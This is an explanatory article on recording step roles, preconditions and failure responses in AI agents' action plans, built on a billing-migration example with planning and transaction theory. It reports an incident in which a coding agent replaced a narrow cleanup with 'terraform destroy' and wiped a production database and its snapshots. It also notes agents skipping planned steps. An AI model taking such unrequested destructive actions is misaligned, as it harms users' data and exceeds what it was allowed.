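# Encoding step importance and failure handling in AI-generated action plans

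## Plans, steps and what can go wrong with them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, for example by reading files, running commands, changing databases or sending messages. For longer tasks, many agents write an action plan, which is a list of the steps they intend to take. These steps vary widely in importance. Some produce what the user asked for, others exist only to prevent damage, and occasionally one is unnecessary. Any step can fail, and what the agent should do next depends largely on which kind of step it was. Most agents' plans contain no information about how important each step is or what to do if it fails. Researchers in automated planning and engineers of database and workflow systems worked on the same problem for decades before language models arrived, and much of what they found also applies to AI agents.

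### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a surrounding program, called a harness, that runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model sends its final message, which can take hundreds of calls.

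The model picks each action after reading the last result, and it can depart from its plan at any point. Those results are also its only information about the state of the world. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls them "ground truth", which holds as long as the tools report correctly. A tool may signal a failure with an error message, or it may fail silently and report success. Silent failures do more damage. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of a database write in a simulated set of everyday apps. Agents completed 45% of tasks after a message reporting failure and 28% after one reporting success.

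The plans are simple. Codex has a tool called `update_plan`, and in the code change *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, OpenAI instructs the model to write a short list of one-sentence steps, each marked pending, in progress or completed. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* that the list helps the model keep its place when the harness compresses a long history. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists the same three statuses plus "deleted". The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between coding agents and the programs that display their work, adds a priority of high, medium or low to each entry, and version 2 also has a status for cancelled steps. None of these formats has a standard status for failed steps.

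Written lists have recently become less common. OpenAI switched `update_plan` off by default on 31 August 2026, according to Vaughan, and Claude Code's newer models keep no written to-do list unless a developer turns the feature on. Codex still writes a plan in free text when a user asks for one to review. An agent without a written plan still has to make the same decisions when something breaks, but nobody can check beforehand how it is likely to make them.

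### Preconditions, effects and goals

In automated planning the word "plan" has a stricter meaning. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, set out the standard definitions. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment; any fact outside the set counts as false. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can run, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. Write pre⁺ for the facts that must be true beforehand and pre⁻ for those that must be false, and write eff⁺ and eff⁻ for the facts that the action adds and removes. The action is applicable in state s if pre⁺ ⊆ s and pre⁻ ∩ s = ∅, and it then leads to the state

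s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

In classical planning, a goal is a set of facts that should be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state left by the previous one. The plan achieves the goal if the final state contains all the goal's facts. For example, the action of switching a billing system to a new database has the precondition that the new database holds the billing records. The action adds the fact "billing reads from the new database" and removes "billing reads from the old one".

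The formula cannot represent failure, because an applicable action always leads to s′. Georgievski and Aiello note that when the actions are calls to web services, a call may fail, the service may never respond, or it may return something the user did not want, such as only business-class tickets from a flight search. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a descriptive model, which gives an action's preconditions and effects, from an operational model, which gives the way to perform it, including how to react to unexpected events. A line such as "back up the table" in an agent's to-do list gives neither the action's preconditions and effects nor the way to perform it.

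Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which began with the planner NOAH in 1975, starts from a task to perform instead of a set of facts to make true. A task is primitive if an operator can execute it directly, and compound otherwise. The domain's author supplies methods for compound tasks. Each method replaces a task with a network of smaller tasks and constraints on them, such as their order. The planner applies methods until only executable actions remain, and these make up the plan. For example, delivering a box to another city breaks down into a truck journey and a flight, and the truck journey breaks down into loading, driving and unloading. Two features of this scheme matter for failures. A task can have several methods, so if one fails, another may be available. The hierarchy also records which task each action serves, and this information is lost if the plan is copied out as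 a list of actions.

Workflow engines run processes whose steps a developer has written down in advance, with their order and usually a rule for handling errors. The engine starts each step and stores its outcome before moving on to the next, so a crash halfway through does not erase the record of what has already run. Anthropic distinguishes such workflows, in which code written beforehand fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. An agent given a list of steps may therefore depart from its order. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes a small workflow that runs every night. At about three o'clock, a function creates a fresh database from the latest backup. Step Functions, Amazon's workflow engine, then starts a second function, which runs a simple counting query to confirm that the restored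 database works. The process deletes the previous day's restored copy only after this check passes.

### The running example

A company keeps its billing records in a table in an old database. It asks an agent to move billing to a new database, and the agent writes this plan:

1. Back up the old billing table.
2. Copy its records to a new database.
3. Check that every record arrived.
4. Point the billing system at the new database.
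5. Delete the old table.
6. Post a summary in the team chat.

The user wants billing to run from the new database, with the old table deleted and no records lost. For simplicity, we assume the company issues no invoices while the agent works, so no new records appear in the old table after the copy.

Agents already do work of this kind. Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026) logs how the makers of a system for running teams of AI agents moved their own production data. The old database was a single 87-gigabyte file. People and agents together copied 24 million rows three times, switched production to the new database at 01:44 one night in November, and had their first error two minutes later.

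The six steps play four roles. A purpose-bearing step does part of what the user asked for, as the switch (step 4) and the deletion (step 5) do. An enabling step matters only because a later step uses its result. The copy (step 2) is an enabling step, since billing cannot run from an empty database. A protective step limits harm without producing any of the requested result, as the backup (step 1) and the check (step 3) do. An optional step, here the chat summary (step 6), is one the agent can skip and still achieve the purpose with every safeguard in place.

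The second half of that last definition covers steps like the backup and the check, which matter when something goes wrong. If nothing does, the outcome is the same without them: billing runs from the new database, the old table is gone and every record is there. Somebody who asked only "would we still get the result without this step?" would wrongly class both as optional.

A step's role also depends on the request. If the user had asked for a second copy of the records for the accountants to work on, the copy would be purpose-bearing. The chat message would be too if the user had asked the agent to let the team know when the old table was gone. An agent that assigns roles from the wording of the steps alone will therefore get some of them wrong. Tracing causal links is more dependable. A causal link records which step produces a condition that a later step or the goal needs.

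### One list, three failures

When a step fails, an agent can respond in five broad ways. It can retry the same call in case the cause has gone away. It can try a different action that has the same effect. It can stop the plan and undo the completed steps, or compensate for the effects of those it cannot undo. It can continue without the step and tell the user about the gap. Or it can ask a person to decide.

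Suppose first that the backup fails because the disk is full. Nothing has changed yet, and the later commands, including the one that deletes the old table, can all run without a backup. An agent that treats the backup as just one of six steps can therefore skip it, complete the other five and report success. If copying garbled some amounts and the check didn't catch the errors, the correct figures are then lost for good. The agent should instead free some space and retry, or back up to another disk. It can start copying in the meantime, since that leaves the old table unchanged. But it should wait to delete the table until there is a backup, and if it can't make one, it should ask before deleting.

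A failed backup often goes unnoticed until someone needs it. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how the Swedish edition of a competition show lost its finished season in 2026. The programme director blamed a failed backup system, which left no way to recover the edit. A newspaper's sources said an AI agent had deleted it, but the broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor".

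Now suppose that the backup, the copy and the check all succeed, but the switch fails because the billing system rejects the new address. Billing still reads from the old table, so continuing down the list is the worst thing the agent could do, because the next step deletes that table. The records would survive in the new database, but the company could not send an invoice. The agent should find out why the system rejected the address, then retry or try another way of making the change. If that fails, it should leave billing on the old table and hold off on the deletion. The copy can stay, as it does no harm. If only some billing servers accepted the new address, the agent should also point those servers back to the old table, or the company will soon be writing invoices into two databases.

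If the chat message fails to send, the agent only needs to mention in its final reply that the summary did not go out, and finish, because the user already has everything they wanted. Undoing the migration at this point would bring back a table the user wanted gone.

No single rule for all steps handles these three cases well, yet single rules are common. *RunAgent* (2026) presents a system that executes written plans step by step. If a step fails more than a set number of times, the system substitutes a response from the language model so that the plan can run to its end. That is sensible when the step was to answer a question, and it would work for the chat message. If the backup failed, however, the model could only supply text, and the plan would continue without a backup. The tests in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) instead end the run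 when any action has an unmet precondition. Stopping would protect the old table after a failed switch, but it would also abandon the whole migration over a full disk. The replanning prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) lets the model choose between starting over and continuing from the last successful action. Starting over after a failed chat message would send the agent to back up a table that no longer exists.

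A priority label like the one in the Agent Client Protocol is only a partial improvement on this. It could mark the chat summary as low priority, but the backup and the switch would presumably both be high. An agent could not infer from these labels that the copy may go ahead without the backup but the deletion may not.

Grigorev built his nightly restore test because his agent had picked the wrong response. In February 2026 he was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with a four-line plan that didn't involve deleting anything. He was using Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file of what it manages. That file was still on his old computer, which Fortune (2026) called "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing systems. Grigorev told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Partway through,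 the agent reported that it could not do this and would run `terraform destroy` instead, which it described as cleaner and simpler. By then it had unpacked an older copy of the file, which covered the live systems of a different project, an online course platform. The command deleted that platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and all the automatic snapshots.

In the terms of the billing example, a cleanup step failed and the agent replaced it with an action that had much wider effects. Leaving the duplicates until morning would probably have done little harm, so the agent could have continued without the cleanup or asked what to do. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. He blames himself for letting the agent run such commands, and now runs every destructive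 one by hand.

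## Finding which steps the goal depends on

Planning researchers work out what a goal depends on in three ways. They trace causal links back from the goal, delete a step to see whether the plan still achieves the goal, or look for facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. All three methods need each step's preconditions and effects, which an agent's to-do list leaves out. For the billing migration, the preconditions and effects could look as follows.

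| Step | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | The old table exists | A backup exists |
| 2. Copy | The old table exists | The new database holds the records |
| 3. Check | The old table exists; the new database holds the records | The copy is checked |
| 4. Switch | The new database holds the records | Billing reads from the new database |
| 5. Delete | The old table exists | The old table is gone |
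| 6. Post summary | Nothing | The summary is in the chat |

For now, we take the goal literally: billing reads from the new database, and the old table is gone. The middle column lists only what each command needs to run. The deletion needs the old table to exist, but it runs just as well without a backup.

### Tracing causal links back from the goal

A causal link connects a step that produces a fact to a later step that needs it, and it holds only if no step in between changes that fact. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2026) describes a short procedure for finding these links in a finished list of steps. The procedure adds an imaginary first step, whose effects are the facts true at the start, and an imaginary last step, whose preconditions are the goal. For each precondition of each step, it then looks for an earlier step that supplies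 the fact, with no step in between that removes it.

Following the links backwards from the goal shows which steps contribute to it. Fink and Yang's *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* calls a step backward justified if it supplies a fact to the goal or to another backward-justified step. In the migration, the switch achieves half of the goal by making billing read from the new database. The switch needs the records to be there, so it depends on the copy, which needs only the old table that exists from the start. The deletion achieves the other half of the goal and also needs only the old table. The trace therefore reaches the copy, the switch and the deletion (steps 2, 4 and 5). No link connects the backup, the check or the chat summary to the goal.

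The amount of computation grows in proportion to E × n², where n is the number of steps and E is the total number of their effects, so it is trivial for a six-step list. However, the method can treat a step as contributing when it doesn't. In Fink and Yang's example, someone pours hot water from a kettle into a cup and then puts the cup in a microwave. Their definition credits the last step that produces a fact, so the microwave step is justified even though the water was already hot. Noor and Siddiqui's procedure picks the earliest possible supplier of the fact, which would leave the microwave step out. In both methods, a link records only one supplier even if there are others, so an agent that looks only at links may overestimate how much a failure matters.

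### Deleting a step to see what breaks

A more direct test is to remove a step and check whether the remaining steps still reach the goal. Fink and Yang call a step well-justified if removing it alone stops the plan from reaching the goal. This test misses unnecessary steps that can only be removed together. Suppose a plan for boiling water is to fill a cup, empty it, fill it again and put it in the microwave. Removing only the emptying breaks the plan because a full cup cannot be filled, and removing only the second filling leaves the cup empty. The plan still works if both steps are removed.

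Greedy justification, also from Fink and Yang, deals with this by removing a step, then every step whose preconditions no longer hold, and repeating this until all the remaining steps can run. If they still reach the goal, the plan did not need any of the removed steps. Nakhost and Müller (2010) later reinvented the method as Action Elimination in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*. Their algorithm goes through the plan once, from the first step to the last. For each step, it simulates the rest of the plan without that step and skips whatever can no longer run. If the goal holds at the end, it deletes the step and everything it skipped. Otherwise, it keeps them. For n steps with at most p preconditions each, the running time is proportional to n² × p.

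In the migration, removing the copy also stops the check and the switch. Billing then never moves, so the copy stays in the plan. The switch and the deletion also stay because each produces part of the goal. Removing the backup, the check or the chat summary stops no other step, and both parts of the goal are still achieved. Action Elimination therefore reduces the plan to copying, switching and deleting, the same three steps that the trace reached.

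The simulation also shows how removing a step affects the others. Without the copy, the deletion can still run, and it would destroy the company's only records. Removing a step stops the same steps that its failure would stop, and all the others will go ahead unless the agent holds them back. This assumes that the failed step did nothing, so the test does not cover a copy that stops halfway.

Greedy deletion does not always find the shortest version of a plan. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an example of a five-step plan in which two steps would be enough. Action Elimination would keep three, because it commits to its first successful deletion. A plan is perfectly justified if no group of steps can be removed without breaking the plan. Checking this is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long plan. Automated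 planners do produce plans with many redundant steps. In the extreme cases that Salerno and colleagues report, half of one planner's actions were redundant in a data-network domain, and 55% of another's were redundant in a hiking domain.

These limits hardly matter for a typical agent's to-do list. A six-step list has only 64 possible subsets, so a program can try them all. Specifying the preconditions and the goal correctly is much harder.

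### Stating what must not be lost

The backup is as dispensable as the chat message under the deletion test, because the goal as written doesn't include the user's wish to lose no records.

The remedy is to state "no record lost" as a separate condition that must hold just before the deletion, when records could be lost. This adds two preconditions to step 5, that a backup exists and that the copy has been checked. Adding the condition to the goal as a third fact about the final state would not make the backup necessary. Classical planning assumes that every action works, so the copy always arrives complete and no record is missing at the end, with or without a backup.

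The user presumably also wants billing to have good records to read throughout. The copy must therefore be checked before the switch, and billing must already be reading from the new database before the deletion. Adding these preconditions changes the result of the deletion test.

| Step removed | Steps it stops, literal version | Goal still reached? | Steps it stops, with safeguards | Goal still reached? |
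|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | None | Yes | 5 | No |
| 2. Copy | 3, 4 | No | 3, 4, 5 | No |
| 3. Check | None | Yes | 4, 5 | No |
| 4. Switch | None | No | 5 | No |
| 5. Delete | None | No | None | No |
| 6. Post summary | None | Yes | None | Yes |

A missing backup now stops only the deletion, which is the right response when the disk is full. A failed copy or switch now also stops the deletion.

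Comparing the two runs also shows each step's role. A step that produces part of the goal is purpose-bearing. Any other step is enabling if even the literal version fails without it, protective if it is needed only when the safeguards are included, and optional if it can be removed in both runs. An agent could record these roles in the plan, along with which steps each failure stops.

Whether a step can be removed can depend on which other steps remain. Suppose the agent makes one backup on a disk and another in cloud storage, and the safeguard requires only one. Tested separately against the full plan, each backup is removable, so an agent that marked both as optional could skip both. Nakhost and Müller point out that when a plan contains two ways of achieving the same thing, successive deletions can remove either one but not both. The agent should therefore run the test again on the remaining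 steps whenever a step fails or it decides to skip one.

### Needed in this plan or in every plan

The deletion test considers only the steps already in the plan. It can show what a failure breaks, but not whether the agent could reach the goal another way. Planners use landmarks for that. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point during every plan that solves the task, counting the initial and final states. The initial facts and the goal facts are therefore trivially landmarks. The interesting ones lie in between and are typically shared preconditions for reaching another landmark. For example, every way of moving billing to the new database requires the records to be there.

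Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning itself and probably harder than finding a perfectly justified plan. A quicker test settles many cases. A program removes every action that could make the fact true and ignores all negative effects, so that nothing true ever becomes false. It can then quickly check whether the goal is still reachable. If it is not, the fact is a landmark, because ignoring negative effects can only make a task easier. To test an action instead of a fact, the program removes only that action.

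Suppose our agent could also fill the new database by restoring the backup into it. If we remove both copying and restoring, the new database stays empty and the switch can never happen, so "the new database holds the records" is a landmark. If we remove only copying, the agent can still make a backup and restore it. Copying is therefore necessary in the six-step plan, but not in every plan. If the copy fails, the agent should look for another way to fill the database. If there is none, replanning won't help, and the agent should stop or ask the user. With the safeguards in place, the existence of a backup is also a landmark, although a backup on one particular disk is not.

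Med and Chrpa's *On Speeding Up Methods for Identifying Redundant Actions in Plans* uses the similar term "plan action landmark" for an action that one particular plan needs to reach its goal, whatever other actions are removed from it. The copy is a plan action landmark in the six-step plan, even though restoring a backup would be an alternative.

The quick test can only prove that there is no other route to the goal. Its simplified world allows plans that would fail in reality, such as deleting the old table and then copying the records out of it. If the goal is still reachable in the test without a failed step, the agent therefore still has to find a plan that works.

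Which steps the goal depends on also varies with the agent's starting state. The agent can read the records from the old table before the migration, but not after the deletion. After a failure, it should therefore check that the goal can still be reached, then repeat the test from the current state. The check comes first because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, every fact counts as a landmark in a task that has no solution.

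### How well language models judge importance

Since agents' plans rarely come with preconditions and effects, the language model usually has to judge by itself which steps matter. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in models from 2024. Its questions were generated from formal descriptions of 13 planning domains, so software could work out the correct answers. Two of the seven types of question match the tests above. Justification questions ask whether a plan still works without a given action or pair of consecutive actions, and landmark questions ask whether a fact must come true in every plan. Across all seven types, GPT-4o answered 78.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and OpenAI's o1-preview 87.3%. On yes-or-no questions, the o1 models made no notable progress.

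These models are long out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. The benchmark also leaves out the difficulty with the backup. Its goals are complete by design, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify something that matters to the user but is missing from the goal.

*How2Everything* and *STEPBENCH* instead use everyday instructions, which nobody can execute automatically. For *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract 351,000 procedures from web pages and kept 7,000 for testing. The model under test writes a procedure for a given goal, and a judge model compares it with the original to find critical failures. These are omissions, unnecessary actions, contradictions or vague instructions serious enough to prevent someone from reaching the goal or make the procedure unusable. This definition works like the deletion test, except that the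 judge model's assessment replaces the simulation.

In one example from Chang and colleagues, the goal is to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment. The seller must notify the other owners and wait 30 days in case one of them wants to buy it. A model left out the wait, and this counted as a critical failure. The wait protects the other owners, and a sale could literally go through without it, but the goal explicitly required the legal procedure for notifying co-owners. If the goal had been only to sell the share, the judge would have had much less reason to object. Chang and colleagues rewrote the goals to spell out such constraints, which users rarely do when they give tasks to an agent.

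The judge, a small model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the majority of human annotators in 80.5% of cases. Its verdicts were still useful for training. When Chang and colleagues rewarded three models for writing procedures in which the judge found no critical failures, each model's score on the benchmark rose by more than 10 points.

In *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) borrowed the same definition and also tested how well models find faults in existing procedures, using 6,885 from the instruction site wikiHow. In one task, they replaced a step with a similar one from another procedure, and the model had to find the replacement. In another, they removed a step, and the model had to choose the missing one from four options. They also shuffled the steps and asked the model for the original order.

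| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash (best setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan without a critical failure | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| Choose the missing step | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Find the wrong step | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| Restore the exact order | 63.0% | 59.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an acceptable plan for more than 90% of goals but found the step that was wrong in only two-thirds of procedures. A model that plans well may therefore not be able to tell which steps matter. The scores are not directly comparable, though, because the judge accepted any workable plan, while the other tasks had a single correct answer, and some steps can be swapped without harm. For procedures with nine or more steps, GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order only 33.1% of the time, but its answers were usually close. Some of the questions were probably also faulty, since human annotators judged only 81.5% of a sample of the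 procedures to be correct.

The high score for writing plans is also less certain than it looks. On procedures published in 2026, the average plan-writing score across all models fell by 16 points, while the scores for finding missing and wrong steps hardly changed. The benchmark's judge agreed with the human majority 82.5% of the time.

How the data was prepared matters more here than these numbers. Before the tests, Rahmani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove steps that were not required to complete the task, such as encouragements and optional variations, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can recognise an optional step. GPT-4.1 could also have removed a protective step because the task can be completed without it, which is the same reason the deletion test drops the backup.

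In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick out important steps for a different purpose, training agents more efficiently. They gave it records of successful runs and had it select at most 30% of the steps in each. It could choose four kinds of step: making a plan, noticing key information, taking a decisive action and correcting an earlier mistake. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate only the selected steps, with the rest of the run still visible as context.

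| Steps used for training | Average score, familiar environments | Average score, new environments |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| Up to 30%, chosen by GPT-4o | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| The 30% that the model found hardest to predict | 53.2 | 22.1 |

GPT-4o's selection contained useful information and was not just a list of the hardest steps. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the runs would have failed without the selected steps. They also count difficulty for the model being trained as part of what makes a step critical. Backing up a table is easy, so a selection like this could well leave it out.

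None of these studies tested whether a model can recognise a protective step when the goal does not mention the harm it prevents. Until someone does, it seems sensible to have the model list the preconditions, effects and safeguards, and to have ordinary code run the deletion test. The code will not make mistakes in the test, but the model may omit a precondition, and the step that supplies it will then look optional. The most important lines to check are therefore the preconditions of steps that destroy something. In the migration, the only such line is the one for deleting the old table.

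## Writing the importance of each step into the plan

Knowing what each step is for helps an agent only if the plan still contains that information when something fails. Planning languages and transaction systems offer five ways to record it: the step's position under a larger task, a flag, a list of acceptable outcomes, numerical weights, and a condition on the action that could do harm. The full disk in the billing example is a good test of all five, because the plan must record that the deletion depends on the backup but the copy does not.

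### A place under a parent task

*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) represents a hierarchical task network (HTN) plan as a set of actions, the ordering constraints between them, and a tree with the original task at its root and the actions as its leaves. The billing migration could look like this:

- Move billing to the new database
  - Secure the old records: back up (step 1)
  - Change over: copy, check, switch (steps 2 to 4)
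  - Retire the old table: delete (step 5)
  - Inform the team: post the summary (step 6)

This format keeps the backup in the plan even if the goal doesn't mention lost records. *HDDL* (2019), which defines a language for HTN problems, counts a plan as a solution only if a planner can derive it from the initial tasks by applying methods. If every method includes the backup, a plan without it is not a solution. To make a step optional, the author writes one method with it and one without. In this example, a second method for the whole migration would leave out "inform the team".

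The tree does not show how a failure in one branch affects the others. The backup sits under "secure the old records", but nothing links it to the deletion, the step that endangers those records. Ordering constraints help a little, because the author can require the backup to come before the deletion and leave its order relative to the copy open. But they fix only the sequence, so the deletion can still run after a failed backup.

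### Vital and non-vital steps

The simplest format is a flag on each step. In *Maintaining Transactional Integrity in Long Running Workflow Services* (Ali, 2012), the workflow designer marks each step as vital or non-vital. If a non-vital step fails, the next step starts as usual, but if a vital step fails, the sequence that contains it also fails and its later steps do not run. Ali's example of a non-vital step is a progress message to the user, which is similar to our chat summary.

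The copy, the switch and the deletion are clearly vital, but neither value suits the backup. If the backup is vital and fails because the disk is full, the migration ends before the copy starts. If it is non-vital, the workflow carries on after the failure and deletes the table with no backup. Running the backup and the copy in parallel doesn't help, because in Ali's model the failure of a vital branch also stops the branches running alongside it.

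The flag also applies to only one step at a time. Suppose again that the agent makes one backup on a disk and another in cloud storage, and either would be enough. If both are non-vital, the deletion still runs even when both fail, but if both are vital, a single failure stops the migration. Ali discusses a vital group containing only non-vital branches, which could mean that at least one of them has to succeed, but regards the combination as close to contradictory.

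A flag also stays the same when the rest of the plan changes. If the user decides to keep the old table, the agent no longer needs the backup, because nothing else in the plan threatens the original records. But if the backup is still marked as vital and fails because the disk is full, the migration would halt. An "optional" label on an agent's to-do list has the same problems.

### Listing the acceptable outcomes

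Leu, Elmagarmid and Boudriga (1990), in *Specification and Execution of Transactions for Advanced Database Applications*, define success for the plan as a whole. In their example, a travel agent needs a flight from one of two airlines, a car from one rental company and a room in one of three hotels. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for successful flight bookings, x₃ for the car and x₄ to x₆ for the hotels. The trip is acceptable if

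(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ x₃ ∧ (x₄ ∨ x₅ ∨ x₆)

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Six combinations of one flight, the car and one room satisfy this. No particular airline is necessary, but one of them is, and the same kind of condition would cover the two backups.

For the original six-step migration, the user might accept three outcomes, listed here from best to worst.

| Outcome | Backup | Copy | Check | Switch | Delete | Summary |
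|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration complete | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Any |
| Billing moved, old table kept | Any | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Not run | Any |
| Billing unchanged | Any | Any | Any | Not run | Not run | Any |

The entries follow *Using Flexible Transactions to Support Multi-system Telecommunication Applications* (1992), in which Ansari, Ness and colleagues describe their prototype, which set up telephone services across a telephone company's independently developed systems and databases.

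The order of the rows matters because both papers' schedulers stop as soon as they reach an acceptable state. If the three rows ranked equally, a scheduler could stop after the switch and never delete the table, or stop before doing anything. It would also never post the summary, because posting it makes no difference to any row. An agent should therefore aim for the top row, accept a lower one only when it cannot reach those above it, and try to post the summary in any case.

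Listing the acceptable outcomes does not prevent an unacceptable one. The list may exclude "table deleted, no backup", but an agent that checks it only at the end will find the problem after the table is gone. Leu and colleagues therefore also let one step depend on another's success, so that the deletion can run only after the backup has succeeded. Actions that can't be compensated for wait in a prepared state until the system decides whether to commit the whole transaction. Some databases can hold back a change this way, but email tools usually can't.

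When no acceptable outcome is reachable, Leu and colleagues ask the user whether to keep the partial results, while Ansari and colleagues abort the transaction and compensate for whatever has already taken effect.

### Weights and soft goals

Importance can also be a number. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, with preferences that a plan may violate for a penalty. In one example, the penalties for violating three preferences are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the second and third has a total penalty of 6, so it is better than a plan that violates the first and third, which has a total of 11. Oversubscription planning uses similar numbers to choose the most valuable set of goals when a planner cannot achieve them all.

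Weights suit the chat summary, which is worth only a little effort, but they are dangerous for the backup. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to leaving the old table in place and 8 to deleting it without a backup. If the disk is too full to make the backup, the planner deletes the table anyway because that has the lower penalty. Raising the penalty for deleting without a backup to 1,000 would prevent this, but that is an indirect way of writing a rule.

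Adding up weights also assumes that the value of one goal does not depend on the others. In *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, Do, Benton and colleagues point out that this is often false, and they assign values to combinations of goals as well as to single goals. A patent application, *Method for solving model-based planning with goal utility dependencies*, gives the examples of a left shoe, which is worthless without the right one, and a second car, which is worth less than the first. A second backup is also worth less than the first. Values for combinations can express these dependencies, but someone has to choose even more numbers.

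### Putting the condition on the deletion

The remaining option is to write the safeguard as a precondition of the step that could do the damage, as in "delete the old table only if a verified backup exists" from the deletion test. If a full disk prevents the backup, the copy can still go ahead but the deletion can't. A backup in cloud storage satisfies the condition as well as one on a disk. If the user decides to keep the old table, the condition is removed along with the deletion, and a failed backup no longer blocks anything.

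Listing "back up the old table" as step 1 gives much weaker protection than making the backup a precondition of the deletion. The agent may skip the step, the command may fail silently, or a clean-up job may remove the backup file before the deletion. An agent that rewrites its plan halfway through may also drop the step, because no other step refers to it. With a precondition, the agent has to establish that the backup exists immediately before it deletes the table.

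The form of the condition also affects whether it prevents an unsafe deletion. PDDL3's `sometime-before` constraint could require a backup to exist at some point before the table is deleted. A plan that makes a backup, removes it and then deletes the table would satisfy this constraint, but it would violate an ordinary precondition, which must hold in the state where the action runs. Gerevini and Long also allow preferences as preconditions, but violating one only adds a penalty and never blocks the action, so "preferably with a backup" would not stop the deletion.

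A precondition protects only against the action it belongs to. Grigorev's agent destroyed a database with a different command from the one he had asked for, and a condition on the original command would not have helped. PDDL3 can also state safety rules that apply to every action in a domain. For the billing records, a suitable rule would be:

`(always (or (old-table-exists) (verified-backup-exists)))`

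This rule covers any command that could remove the table and also forbids the agent from removing the backup later in the plan. Outside a planner, a developer could have the harness check the same rule before each call that might delete data.

### A full record for one step

With the other information that an agent needs after a failure, the record for step 5 could look like this.

| Field | Entry for "Delete the old table" | Who should supply it |
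|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The user wants the old table gone | User |
| Role | Purpose-bearing | Code, using the deletion test |
| Preconditions | Billing reads from the new database; the copy is checked; a test restore of the backup contains every record | User names the safeguards; model turns them into checks |
| Success test | The database no longer lists the table, and billing can still open an old invoice | Model |
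| Side effects | Indexes and access rights on the table disappear; reports that still read from it stop working | Tool provider for the first, user for the second |
| Undo action | Restore the table and its access rights from the backup | Tool provider |
| Retry limit | Two retries, each after checking that the table still exists | Tool provider |
| Response to failure | Keep the table, post the summary and tell the user that the table is still there | User |

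The fields depend on each other. The undo action works only if the backup does, and without a working undo action the deletion would be a pivot step, which commits the plan. For a protective step, the role should also name what the step protects against, such as "protective, for step 5", so the agent can tell when it no longer needs the step.

The older systems leave these judgements to people. In Ali's system, the workflow designer sets the flags, and the system never examines the business reasons for them. Gerevini and Long have the user choose the weights. With AI agents, the model usually writes the whole plan, although it may not know what the user would hate to lose or what side effects a tool has. A tool provider can describe side effects and undo actions once, and every plan that uses the tool can reuse the description. The user has to say which losses are unacceptable and which partial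 results would do. The model can draft everything else, but it should not be able to relax a safeguard on its own. Otherwise, it could continue after a failed backup by relabelling the backup as optional.

Eight fields for each of six steps make 48 entries, and most would be obvious or empty. There is also some evidence that adding to a plan can make an agent perform worse. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program for fixing software bugs, with four models and eight variations of its instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. When they added runs of the existing tests at the beginning and end, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output distracted it from the rest of the plan. This is only indirect evidence against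 long records, because they added steps rather than fields.

Two of the models wrote a reproduction test more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only that step. A short plan should therefore still list the protective steps. A reasonable compromise is to write full records only for steps that destroy something or are hard to undo, and to give each of the others one line stating its role and which steps depend on it. Repeating a short plan also adds little text, and repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models.

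### Whether agents follow the plans they write

A model can skip steps in a plan given in its prompt. In Liu and colleagues' runs, three of the four models tended to skip the reproduction test that the plan called for. Skipping it was sometimes reasonable, since GPT-5 mini did so mostly on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

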